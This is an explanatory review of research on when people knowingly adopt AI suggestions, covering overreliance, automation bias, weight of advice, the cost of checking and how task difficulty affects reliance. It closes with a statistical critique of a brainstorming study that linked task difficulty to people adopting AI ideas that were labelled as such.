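# When people knowingly adopt AI suggestions: task difficulty, reliance and overtrust

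## Reliance, overreliance and what counts as knowing adoption

People who use AI systems such as ChatGPT often adopt an answer or idea knowing that a machine produced it. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study when people do this. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which a person receives advice from an AI but makes the final decision. The main questions are whether people rely on AI more when a task is hard, whether they rely on it too much, and whether they know they are doing it.

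Suppose a parent has promised a school committee a new fundraising idea. After half an hour, she has thought only of things the school has already tried. She asks a chatbot for ten suggestions and picks the seventh, a day when retired tradespeople mend household goods for a donation. She proposes it that evening.

She has relied on the chatbot, because reliance means acting on an AI's suggestion, whatever one thinks of it. Trust is the belief or feeling that the AI's output is good. She may have little trust in the chatbot, and perhaps uses an idea she finds mediocre because the meeting starts at seven. Overreliance means following an AI's suggestion when it is wrong or worse than what the person would have done without it, so she overrelied if she would have found something better by herself. She overtrusts the chatbot if she thinks the idea is better than it is. This is also knowing adoption,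 because she knows where the idea came from. If a friend had passed the idea on to her, it would have been knowing adoption only with disclosure, meaning that the friend told her an AI had produced it.

### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people act on advice.

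Reported trust and reliance do go together to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust questionnaire correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. Some studies measure intended reliance rather than trust or behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for instance, asked people how willing they would be to rely on a system for later tasks. Their answers express an attitude and cannot substitute for a record of what people did with a particular piece of advice.

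### Four outcomes of advice

Schoeffer and colleagues sort decisions made with AI advice into four types: correct adherence (following right advice), wrong adherence (following wrong advice), correct overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and wrong overriding (rejecting right advice). Overall accuracy counts correct adherence and correct overriding together, so it can stay the same even when the mix of the four types changes a lot. In the invented figures below, Ruth and Omar each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 70 times. Each would have got 60 right alone.

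| Outcome | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 66 | 46 |
| Overrides right advice | 4 | 24 |
| Follows wrong advice | 24 | 4 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 6 | 26 |
| **Correct decisions** | **72** | **72** |

Ruth and Omar both gain twelve points over working alone, and both do slightly better than the AI. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would report the same result for both, but Ruth followed 24 of the 30 wrong suggestions and Omar followed 4. This difference would affect their accuracy if the AI got worse, as it might on harder questions. If its advice were right only 50 times in 100, and they followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, Ruth would get about 57 decisions right and Omar about 76.

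Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build this distinction into their definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. They then calculate the loss from following too often or too seldom separately from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also warn that one cannot diagnose failures of reliance from team accuracy, and their experiment shows why. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and some could see whether the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications. Visible agreement did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, but it made them follow the advice more, even though the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

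Splitting results by whether the AI was right is the obvious remedy, but the split figures need care too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of help, "top-2" assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 items that the AI had answered correctly. On 76 items that it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper takes this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. That seems a little strong. Some participants may well have followed bad advice, but as a group they were no less accurate with help than without it on the items the AI got wrong.

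Researchers have not agreed on how to measure overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen used accuracy as a measure, and thirteen used some measure of overreliance. In what they call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied. Under the "appropriateness" view, researchers consider only cases in which one is correct and the other is wrong when comparing the person's first answer with the AI's advice. They measure how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice. Two of the 22 studies take a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

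The choice between these views matters a great deal for hard tasks. Suppose someone ignores the AI, and her mistakes on yes-or-no questions are unrelated to the AI's. On easy questions she is right 90% of the time, so out of 30 that the AI gets wrong, she will give the same wrong answer on about 3 by chance. On hard questions she is right 60% of the time, so she will give the same wrong answer on about 12 out of 30. The traditional count would show four times as much overreliance on the hard questions, even though she never relied on the AI.

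To tell whether advice influenced an answer or merely matched it, an experimenter needs either a comparison group without advice or a first answer from each person before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected first answers. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people who have given a first answer may stick to it, and that many real decisions involve no independent first answer. The parent with the school committee, for example, did not have one.

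She also had no answer key. Raees and Papangelis point out that existing measures mostly suit classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. They add that few researchers have worked on measures for such output. For a fundraising idea, overreliance can mean little more than that the idea was worse than the one she would have come up with without AI. To establish that, researchers need outside judges and a comparison group that had no AI.

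### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers express the distance as a fraction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who first estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.) When people overshoot the advice, researchers commonly set the value to 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the fraction is undefined.

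The fraction measures how far a person moved toward the advice, whether or not the advice was good. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

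The average weight people give to advice can also match almost nobody's actual behaviour. The family doctors in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.54, one of the highest in the literature, but ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. The mean therefore doesn't show that they routinely split the difference. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which puts the typical mean at 0.3, repeats an older warning that such means can hide a mixture of strategies.

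Two ideas have no midpoint the way two numbers do, so experiments on ideas need another measure. One option is an adoption score, which measures how similar a person's own idea is to the AI ideas they saw. A brainstorming experiment that labelled AI ideas as such used this kind of score and seemed to find more adoption on harder prompts.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment and called this "algorithm appreciation".

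Automation bias has more to do with attention than with preference. People relying on a machine's cue use it instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. In the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, the cue is a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, on hiring, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) both use this definition. Automation bias includes omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone acts on the machine's wrong recommendation.

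### What "difficult" can mean

Writers on AI advice use "difficult" for at least three properties of a task. The first is task difficulty in the strict sense, which is how badly people do without help. The second is task complexity, the number of elements a person must consider together. The third is checking effort, the time and work needed to find out whether a suggested answer is right.

A task can become more complex without becoming much harder. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulated system, with one dangerous prescription hidden in each case. Simple cases contained six pieces of information and complex ones seventeen. Without computer alerts, students missed the dangerous prescription in 45.8% of the simple cases and 48.3% of the complex ones. The study found no effect of complexity on automation bias, but because the failure rates were so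 similar, this is weak evidence about what happens when people fail more often.

The effort needed to check an answer also varies separately from the difficulty of the task. An anagram may take ten minutes to solve and two seconds to check. A one-page summary of a long report takes no effort to accept, but checking it properly means reading the report. Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias may depend on how complex it is to verify that the automation is working. A pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), asked people whether they could solve problems themselves and whether they could verify the answers. On simple problems, all of them thought they could determine the answer independently, while 86.4% thought they could verify it. These are self-assessments, not measures of performance. In the same study, people did not simply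 consult AI more as perceived difficulty rose.

Studies differ in which of these properties they vary, and an author's choice of label doesn't reliably indicate which one. Raees and Papangelis, for example, use "difficulty" and "complexity" interchangeably. Two experiments on "hard tasks" can therefore get different results without contradicting each other.

### What "knowingly" can mean

"Knowingly" is ambiguous in a similar way. The parent knew that the source was an AI, but she may or may not have noticed how much of her final proposal came from it. She may have decided to rely on the chatbot rather than think the matter through, or she may have just stopped thinking once she saw a usable idea.

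Whether participants knew a suggestion came from an AI is the easiest of these to establish, because an experimenter can label the AI's contributions and ask participants afterwards whether they saw and believed the labels.

To find out whether people notice that they have used a suggestion, a study has to compare their own account with a measure of what influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people product descriptions, AI summaries of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, and recorded their opinion of the product after each step. Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had shifted their opinion more in 27–28%. The researchers call this gap "unrecognized reliance". They had not planned the analysis in advance, and a helpfulness ranking is only a rough substitute for a report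 of influence, since someone can find the reviews more helpful and still realise that the summary swayed them. In about two thirds of cases, participants did rank the source that had influenced them more as the more helpful one.

Noticing an AI's influence may do little to reduce it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice about stocks, participants recognised when the AI was tailoring its arguments to their circumstances and acknowledged its influence, but this did not protect them from it. The paper also cites an earlier finding that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence, even among people who believed the label.

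The decision to rely on AI is the hardest part of knowing adoption to observe. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a theoretical model, lets each simulated user solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking, or use the answer and make the extra effort to verify it. An experiment that offered people these options openly, and recorded their choice before they answered, could show deliberate delegation. Most studies have to infer it from traces such as time spent or sources opened, which can mislead. Someone who opens no source may have reasonably decided to trust the AI or may not have been paying attention. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still made errors by following the machine, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". An experiment that labels its AI ideas and then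 scores how closely people's own ideas resemble them can establish that people knew the source, but showing whether they noticed the borrowing or chose it requires other evidence.

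## Why a harder task can justify more reliance, and when it does not

People who follow an AI more on hard tasks may be trusting it too much, or they may be relying on it sensibly. Telling the difference requires a standard of sensible reliance. One short calculation gives the best distance to move a numerical estimate towards the AI's advice, and another shows when checking is worth the effort for answers that are either right or wrong.

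### The best weight on advice

Suppose a woman estimates how many people attended a street festival and then sees an AI's estimate. Assume that neither estimate tends to be too high or too low. Assume also that the two errors are independent, so that her guessing too high gives no hint about whether the AI did. If w is her weight of advice, the average squared error of her final estimate is

w² × (AI's error variance) + (1 − w)² × (person's error variance)

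where each error variance is the average squared error of one estimate alone. The total is smallest when

best weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

Suppose a person is estimating a number of people and can combine her estimate with an AI's. On an easy question, each has a typical error of 10 people. Squaring gives 100 for both, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.5. On a hard question, her typical error grows to 60 and the AI's to 30, so the best weight is 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 900), or 0.8. But if the AI's typical error had also grown to 60, the best weight would still be 0.5. A harder question justifies more reliance only if the AI's error grows by a smaller factor than the person's.

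People can also rely more on AI for hard questions and still rely on it too little. If the woman gives the AI's answer a weight of 0.3, a common average in experiments, her typical error on the easy question is 7.6, close to the best possible 7.1. On the hard question where the AI's error is 30, the same weight gives her a typical error of 43, while the best possible is 27. Doubling the weight to 0.6 would reduce her error but still leave the weight below the best value, 0.8.

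She can also go wrong by misjudging the AI. If she thinks its typical error has stayed at 10 when it has grown to 60, the same as hers, she will give the advice a weight of 0.97. Her typical error will then be 58, compared with 42 if she had weighted the two estimates equally.

Whether an AI's errors grow more slowly than people's as tasks get harder depends on the system and the task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. This is a very strong case for relying on the model more for harder problems. Yet participants asked to predict its results expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the drop they expected was only about half as steep as the one other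 participants expected for a human.

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux picked easy problems on which humans beat the AI (78% to 66%) and hard ones on which the AI beat humans (66% to 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, with feedback after each, and then settled on a policy. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems, but some participants chose it for both kinds, wrongly relying on it for the easy ones. This share was 34% when the experimenters presented the AI as human-like and 15% when they presented it as a black box. The researchers had selected the problems to tempt people into this error, so we can infer little from the percentages about everyday use.

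The formula also depends on independent errors, and a person and an AI that learned from the same misleading sources may go wrong together. *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports simulations that combined several estimates, with more weight on the more accurate ones. When errors were independent, the combination beat the best single estimator by 42.2%. At an error correlation of 0.6 the advantage shrank to 4.4%, and at 0.8 the combination was 4.8% worse. In the festival example, with typical errors of 60 and 30, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to raise the best weight on the AI's figure from 0.8 to 1, so the woman should adopt that figure unchanged.

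### When checking is worth the effort

The weight formula has no term for effort, and nobody can move 80% of the way towards a yes. For an answer that is either right or wrong, a person who has already consulted the AI can accept it or check it. Checking pays only if

value of a right answer × chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking finds and fixes the error > checking cost

In the invented example below, a right answer is worth 1, so a penalty of 0.10 for the effort of checking means that checking is as unwelcome as losing a tenth of that value.

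| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | 3% | 25% |
| Checking fixes the error | 90% | 30% |
| Expected gain from checking | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| Checking cost | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Sensible choice | Check | Accept |
| Errors let through per 100 tasks | 0.3 | 25 |

The AI is wrong about eight times as often on the hard task, but a sensible person lets through more than eighty times as many errors. Most of the increase comes from the difficulty of checking. If the AI were wrong 25% of the time but checking took as little effort and were as effective as on the easy task, the person would check and let through only 2.5 errors per 100. Higher stakes would make checking worthwhile on the hard task too, once a right answer is worth more than about 1.33, but checking would still leave 17.5 errors per 100.

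An experimenter who measured overreliance by counting the wrong answers people accepted would find a great deal of it on the hard task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging people this way, because nobody knows in advance which recommendations will turn out wrong. It contrasts this "outcome-graded" view of reliance with a "strategy-graded" one, where deferring is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, someone who would get fewer than 75 of the 100 hard tasks right alone is following a good strategy by accepting all the AI's answers, even though 25 of them are wrong.

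Workers can choose how long to check an AI's output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ) and κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute is less likely to reveal an error, so a sensible worker eventually stops. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a found error takes 10 minutes to repair, and missing one means losing 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

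Above that threshold, a worker who checks for the best length of time misses errors in 0.85% of tasks, however often the AI is wrong, because a worse AI makes it worthwhile to check for longer. The rate does rise when errors are harder to find. If finding one took 50 minutes on average instead of 5, the threshold would rise to about 8.5%, and so would the rate of missed errors for any AI that is wrong more often than that.

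The discussion so far has assumed that the person has already turned to the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the option of doing the task by hand. In its model, a worker who catches an AI error must redo the task and may fail, which is one reason checking fixes fewer errors on hard tasks. In one version, as difficulty rises from 0 to 1, the worker's chance of success falls from 100% to 50% and the AI's from 100% to 30%. The AI's larger drop in accuracy is a reason to rely on it less as tasks get harder, but doing the task by hand also takes more effort.

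In Huang and colleagues' model, when a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 who cannot spot any AI errors delegates a task of difficulty 0.9, the chance of success falls from 55% to 37%. Success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, so this reduces the worker's expected payoff by about 2.5 points, but delegating saves 4.5 points of effort, leaving the worker 2 points ahead. The employer, who cares more about success and less about effort, loses about 3.3 points. Huang and colleagues call such cases rational over-delegation, and they can arise without any bias or false belief. Shortage of time has a similar effect in the model, since a worker who has time for neither the task nor a proper check may have to accept the AI's answer.

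### Overtrust on a hard task

Suppose the person in the table still believes the AI is wrong on 25% of hard tasks, when it is really wrong on 60%. She calculates the gain from checking as 0.075, which is less than the cost of 0.10, so she accepts the answers. The real gain would have been 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.18, so she should have checked. She lets through 60 errors per 100 tasks instead of 42. She used the same decision rule as before, and it would have led her to check if she had known the true error rate.

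A user who accepts an AI's answers to hard questions without checking them behaves the same way whether her belief about how often it is wrong is correct or false, so a record of what she accepted isn't enough to detect overtrust. An experimenter also has to find out how often she thinks the AI is wrong and compare that with how often it actually is.

Overestimating the AI's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. If she believes the AI is wrong 60% of the time when it is actually wrong 25% of the time, she loses 0.025 per task to needless checking, compared with 0.08 from overtrust. Lijo finds the same asymmetry. In his example, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the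 AI errs often enough that the worker does some checking either way.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each business brief when it was told that the system drafting the briefs erred one-tenth as often as it really did. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer's instructions stated explicit costs, which people using a chatbot are not given.

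### Accepting without weighing

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, at least roughly and perhaps without noticing, and rely on the AI when engaging isn't worth it. As an everyday example, they mention that people rarely pick a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

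The rival account is that people accept an answer out of habit, because their attention is elsewhere or because it reads well. Psychologists use the term "fluency heuristic" for treating ease of processing as a sign of truth (*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, 2025). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators got worse at recognising chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of older research, links complacency mainly to attention, and says it occurs when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. The recent idea of "cognitive surrender" to chatbots is a similar explanation.

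Some use of AI looks more like habit than calculation. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", which is unlikely to have saved them much effort.

The accounts make different predictions about how often people accept wrong answers:

| What increases | If people weigh costs | If people accept by habit or fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | They accept fewer | Little change |
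| Checking cost | They accept more | Little change |
| Difficulty | They accept more if checking gets much harder, but may accept fewer if only the AI's error rate rises | Little change, or more if the task uses up their attention |

Both accounts are consistent with more reliance on hard tasks and with no change, so varying difficulty is a poor way to tell them apart. A better experiment raises the reward for a right answer, or makes checking easier without changing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues did both in experiments with AI explanations.

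Even then, the accounts are hard to separate. Someone may take a fluent answer as evidence that the AI is accurate, then weigh the trade-offs sensibly but with an estimated error rate that is far too low. That would be overtrust in the sense of the worked example. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter could tell people the true error rate and vary only how well the answers read.

A habit of accepting suggestions may also have begun as a way to save effort. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), on AI suggestions for student writing, describes an everyday case. If suggestions arrive in a batch with one button to accept them all, accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among them takes a judgment and an action for each. The paper also cites mental shortcuts as a cause, and either explanation would produce the same record of clicks.

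The same problem arose in older research on automation. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that apparent complacency may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often the operator of a flight simulator ought to look at an automated task. By that standard, people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less well. This is better evidence of complacency than a low rate of looking alone, since a low rate might be the right one.

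### A simulation of reliance and difficulty

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* combines costs and beliefs in a simulation where beliefs change with experience. Each of its 400 agents faces 100 tasks. For each task, an agent estimates the payoff from solving it alone, accepting the AI's suggestion or verifying that suggestion. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but the choice is partly random, so it sometimes picks a worse one.

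Each agent keeps a tally of how often the AI seems to have been correct, partly correct or wrong. This tally is a Dirichlet belief, a standard way of learning the probabilities of several outcomes from counts. When an agent verifies an answer, it learns the answer's true quality and adds to the right category. When it accepts an answer unchecked, it adds a smaller amount and may record the answer as better than it was. Agents that rarely check therefore learn slowly and with a bias in the AI's favour.

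Overreliance here is an average score over all decisions, not just those where the AI was wrong. When an agent accepts an answer without checking it, the decision scores 1 if the answer was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was correct. As tasks go from easy to hard, overreliance rises from about 0.02 to 0.38 with a poor AI. With a good AI, it reaches only 0.16 on the hard tasks.

This makes the rise less informative than it looks, because the simulation assumes that the AI makes more errors on harder tasks. An agent that accepted every answer unchecked would score higher on hard tasks than on easy ones without changing its behaviour. A score above zero also doesn't mean that an agent has made a mistake. In the paper's example, an AI is correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%. If accepting its answers is the best policy, an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs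 still scores 0.15.

Other causes of the rise are also assumptions. As tasks get harder, solving and verifying both take more effort, and agents get worse at solving tasks and at spotting wrong answers. The simulation derives the combined effect of all these assumptions on agents that learn as they go. After learning on mostly hard tasks with a poor AI, agents relied on it heavily, with an overreliance of 0.28, even though they expected its answers to score only about 0.5 out of 1.

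The paper also adds something closer to habit, by making unchecked acceptance more attractive to agents whose neighbours do it. As this social pull goes from zero to its highest setting, the share of decisions that agents verify falls from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rises from 0.30 to 0.52. With a moderate pull, cutting the effort of verification to a quarter raises verification only from 4% to 12%. But the modeller chose the strength of the pull.

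The paper presents its results as qualitative and does not fit the model to data on people. It shows that learning agents can end up overrelying on the AI for hard tasks, given the checking effort and error rates it assumes. A modeller who made checking easier or the AI more dependable on such tasks would get a different curve. To find out which curve describes real users, researchers would need to record how often people verify answers, how much effort that takes and how their trust changes afterwards. The paper suggests measuring all three over many sessions of AI-assisted work.

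## The brainstorming experiment that linked task difficulty to labelled AI ideas

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues report that "participants may knowingly adopt AI ideas when the task is difficult". The claim comes from a 2023 online experiment in which 844 volunteers contributed 3,414 ideas. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and was published in 2025.

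The volunteers did a version of the alternate uses task, a common creativity test in which people think of an unusual use for an everyday object. The objects were a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, they first read example ideas and ranked them by creativity. Then they wrote one idea of their own.

The researchers varied the source of the six examples. In the control condition, people had written all six. In the other four conditions, ChatGPT-3.5 had written some of them. Participants saw two AI ideas under "low exposure" and more under "high exposure", and at each level the AI ideas were either labelled or unlabelled. The researchers asked ChatGPT for ideas of about five words, the average length of a human idea, so that length would not reveal which ideas came from AI. A participant who finished all five trials saw each object and each condition once,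 but the average participant finished four.

The human examples were the latest ideas from earlier participants who had the same object in the same condition, so each new idea became an example for the people who came next. This chain restarted after 20 participants, with ideas from older studies as its first examples. In the AI conditions, even the human examples could be influenced by AI ideas that earlier participants had seen.

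About 41% of the volunteers came through a newsletter for creative professionals and 35% through a Reddit forum about interesting websites. Their reward was feedback on how creative they were compared with other people and with AI.

A fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3 scored each idea for originality, the paper's measure of creativity. Seeing AI ideas made no detectable difference to the average score (p = 0.97 across the five conditions), but high exposure to them made the ideas as a group more varied. The effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labelled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference from the control condition and 1 means that every value is higher. In the control condition, ideas grew more alike as a chain went on, and high exposure to AI ideas counteracted this.

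### How the researchers measured adoption and difficulty

To find out whether people had taken over AI ideas, Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated an adoption score for each idea:

adoption score = 100 × highest cosine similarity between the person's idea and any AI idea they saw

A language model called SBERT turns each idea into a long list of numbers, and ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Flower pot" should score high with "planter for herbs" and low with "boat bumper". The researchers used the highest similarity to any example, not the average, because someone who borrows from a list of examples has probably borrowed from one of them.

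High exposure raises the adoption score even if nobody borrows anything, because more AI ideas create more chances for a coincidental match. Suppose each AI idea has a 10% chance of closely resembling what a person would have written anyway. The chance of at least one close match is 19% with two AI ideas on the screen and 41% with five. The researchers recognise this, so they don't interpret the overall difference in adoption between conditions and instead look at how adoption varied between objects and between people.

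The researchers ranked the five objects by the average creativity of the control group's ideas, and counted the object with the least creative ideas as the hardest. This is close to the strict meaning of task difficulty, which is how badly people do without help, although the control group could look at six human examples.

The researchers, however, chose the five objects because the scoring model agreed best with human judges on them, not because they differed in difficulty, and the objects may all have been about equally hard. In a pool of older human and ChatGPT ideas for the same objects, average originality on a scale from 1 to 5 was less than 0.3 points higher for the shoe, the best object, than for the tire, the worst. The averages for the bottle and the table were 0.007 points apart. In the experiment, each object had about 137 control ideas. If those ideas varied as much as the older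 ones, the difference between two objects' averages would have a standard error of about 0.09 points. With gaps this small, some of the objects could easily have ranked differently in a second control group.

### A correlation based on five objects

Under high exposure, the rank correlation between an object's difficulty and its average adoption score was 0.8 when the AI ideas were labelled and 0.3 when they were not. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Ashkinaze and colleagues see the result as consistent with a sentence-writing study by Roemmele and with research on electronic prescribing by Goddard and colleagues, but they call it speculative because they had only five objects.

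For five objects without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − (sum of squared rank differences ÷ 20)

so 0.8 means a sum of 4 and 0.3 means a sum of 14. The invented rankings below produce exactly these values.

| Object | Difficulty rank | Adoption rank with labels | Adoption rank without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |
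| **Rank correlation with difficulty** | | **0.8** | **0.3** |

The two adoption rankings differ only because object B drops from third place to fifth, which moves D and E up one place each.

If adoption had nothing to do with difficulty, all 120 possible orderings of the five objects would be equally likely. FindStat, an online database of combinatorics, lists half the sum of squared rank differences for each ordering, which determines the correlation. Eight of the 120 orderings give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.067. Including equally strong negative correlations doubles it to 0.133. For the correlation of 0.3, 41 orderings give a value at least as high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.34. Neither result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With five objects, only a perfect match between the rankings could have been significant in a two-sided test, since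 even a correlation of 0.9 would give a p-value of 0.083.

The claim about *knowing* adoption requires a higher correlation with labels than without, not just a high correlation with labels. Two orderings drawn at random have correlations with difficulty that differ by 0.5 or more about 54% of the time. That figure treats the two adoption rankings as unrelated. Because they rank the same objects, they may tend to agree, which would make such a wide gap rarer, but nothing here suggests it would be rare enough to count as evidence.

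More participants would have made each object's average more precise, but they wouldn't have solved this problem, because there would still have been only five objects, which differ in many ways besides difficulty. For example, people may have adopted more AI ideas for tires because it's hard to think of ideas for tires, or because ChatGPT happened to have good ones.

### Similar ideas without copying

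The adoption score also cannot distinguish copying from coincidence, and testing more objects would not fix this by itself. Someone who suggests a tire swing after seeing an AI suggest one may have copied it, or may have thought of the most obvious use for an old tire. If an object has few obvious uses, people and ChatGPT will keep coming up with the same ones. The control group's ideas for that object will also tend to score low for originality, so the object will count as difficult. Adoption scores could then rise with difficulty even if nobody copied an idea.

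The unlabelled condition partly controls for chance resemblance, which should be just as common there. If the correlation were reliably higher with labels than without, it would be hard to attribute the difference to some objects having few obvious uses. But with only five objects, there is no reliable difference between the conditions.

A better correction would use a control group of people who never saw the AI ideas. For each object, a researcher would score the control group's ideas against the same AI ideas, using the same number of them, and subtract that score from the score of the people who saw the AI ideas. In the invented example below, borrowing appears greater for the hard object in the raw scores but is greater for the easy one after the correction.

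| | Easy object | Hard object |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption score of people who saw the AI ideas | 26 | 34 |
| Score of people who did not see them | 20 | 31 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 |

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a baseline of this kind. Their 47 participants completed two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers compared every text with the suggestion for that task, whether or not its writer had seen it. On the SBERT measure, average similarity was 0.676 for writers who had seen the suggestion and 0.642 for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Without the baseline, 0.676 might have looked like heavy borrowing. Three other measures, of shared words, structure and sentiment, showed higher similarity among writers who had seen the suggestion, so SBERT may also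 miss some kinds of influence.

Ashkinaze and colleagues already have the control group's ideas and the AI ideas for all five objects, so they could make the correction without new participants. The baseline would still be imperfect, because the control group saw more human examples than the other groups did, and those examples influenced people too. Also, no similarity score can detect someone who reads an AI idea and deliberately writes something different.

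### What participants knew

Before they began, all participants read that they would see ideas "from prior participants and even from AI (i.e., ChatGPT)". Those in the unlabelled conditions therefore had good reason to suspect that some examples came from ChatGPT, though they could not be sure which. This means the experiment lacked the comparison that the word "knowingly" suggests, between people who knew that some ideas came from AI and people who did not.

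Participants also went through the conditions in varying order, so someone could do two trials with labels, learn what ChatGPT's ideas look like, and then do one without labels. The experiment therefore compares people who could see which ideas came from AI with people who could only guess. This probably makes any effect of the labels look smaller than it would in a comparison with people who didn't know AI was involved, which weakens the paper's finding that labels had no overall effect.

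Even with labels, the experiment can't show whether people noticed or intended their borrowing. A participant might read "planter" next to an AI label, forget it, and later write "flower pot" as her own idea. Her adoption score would match that of someone who ran out of ideas and deliberately took ChatGPT's. The ranking task might help a little, because people who borrow on purpose will presumably choose ideas they ranked near the top, but unconscious borrowers might favour those ideas too.

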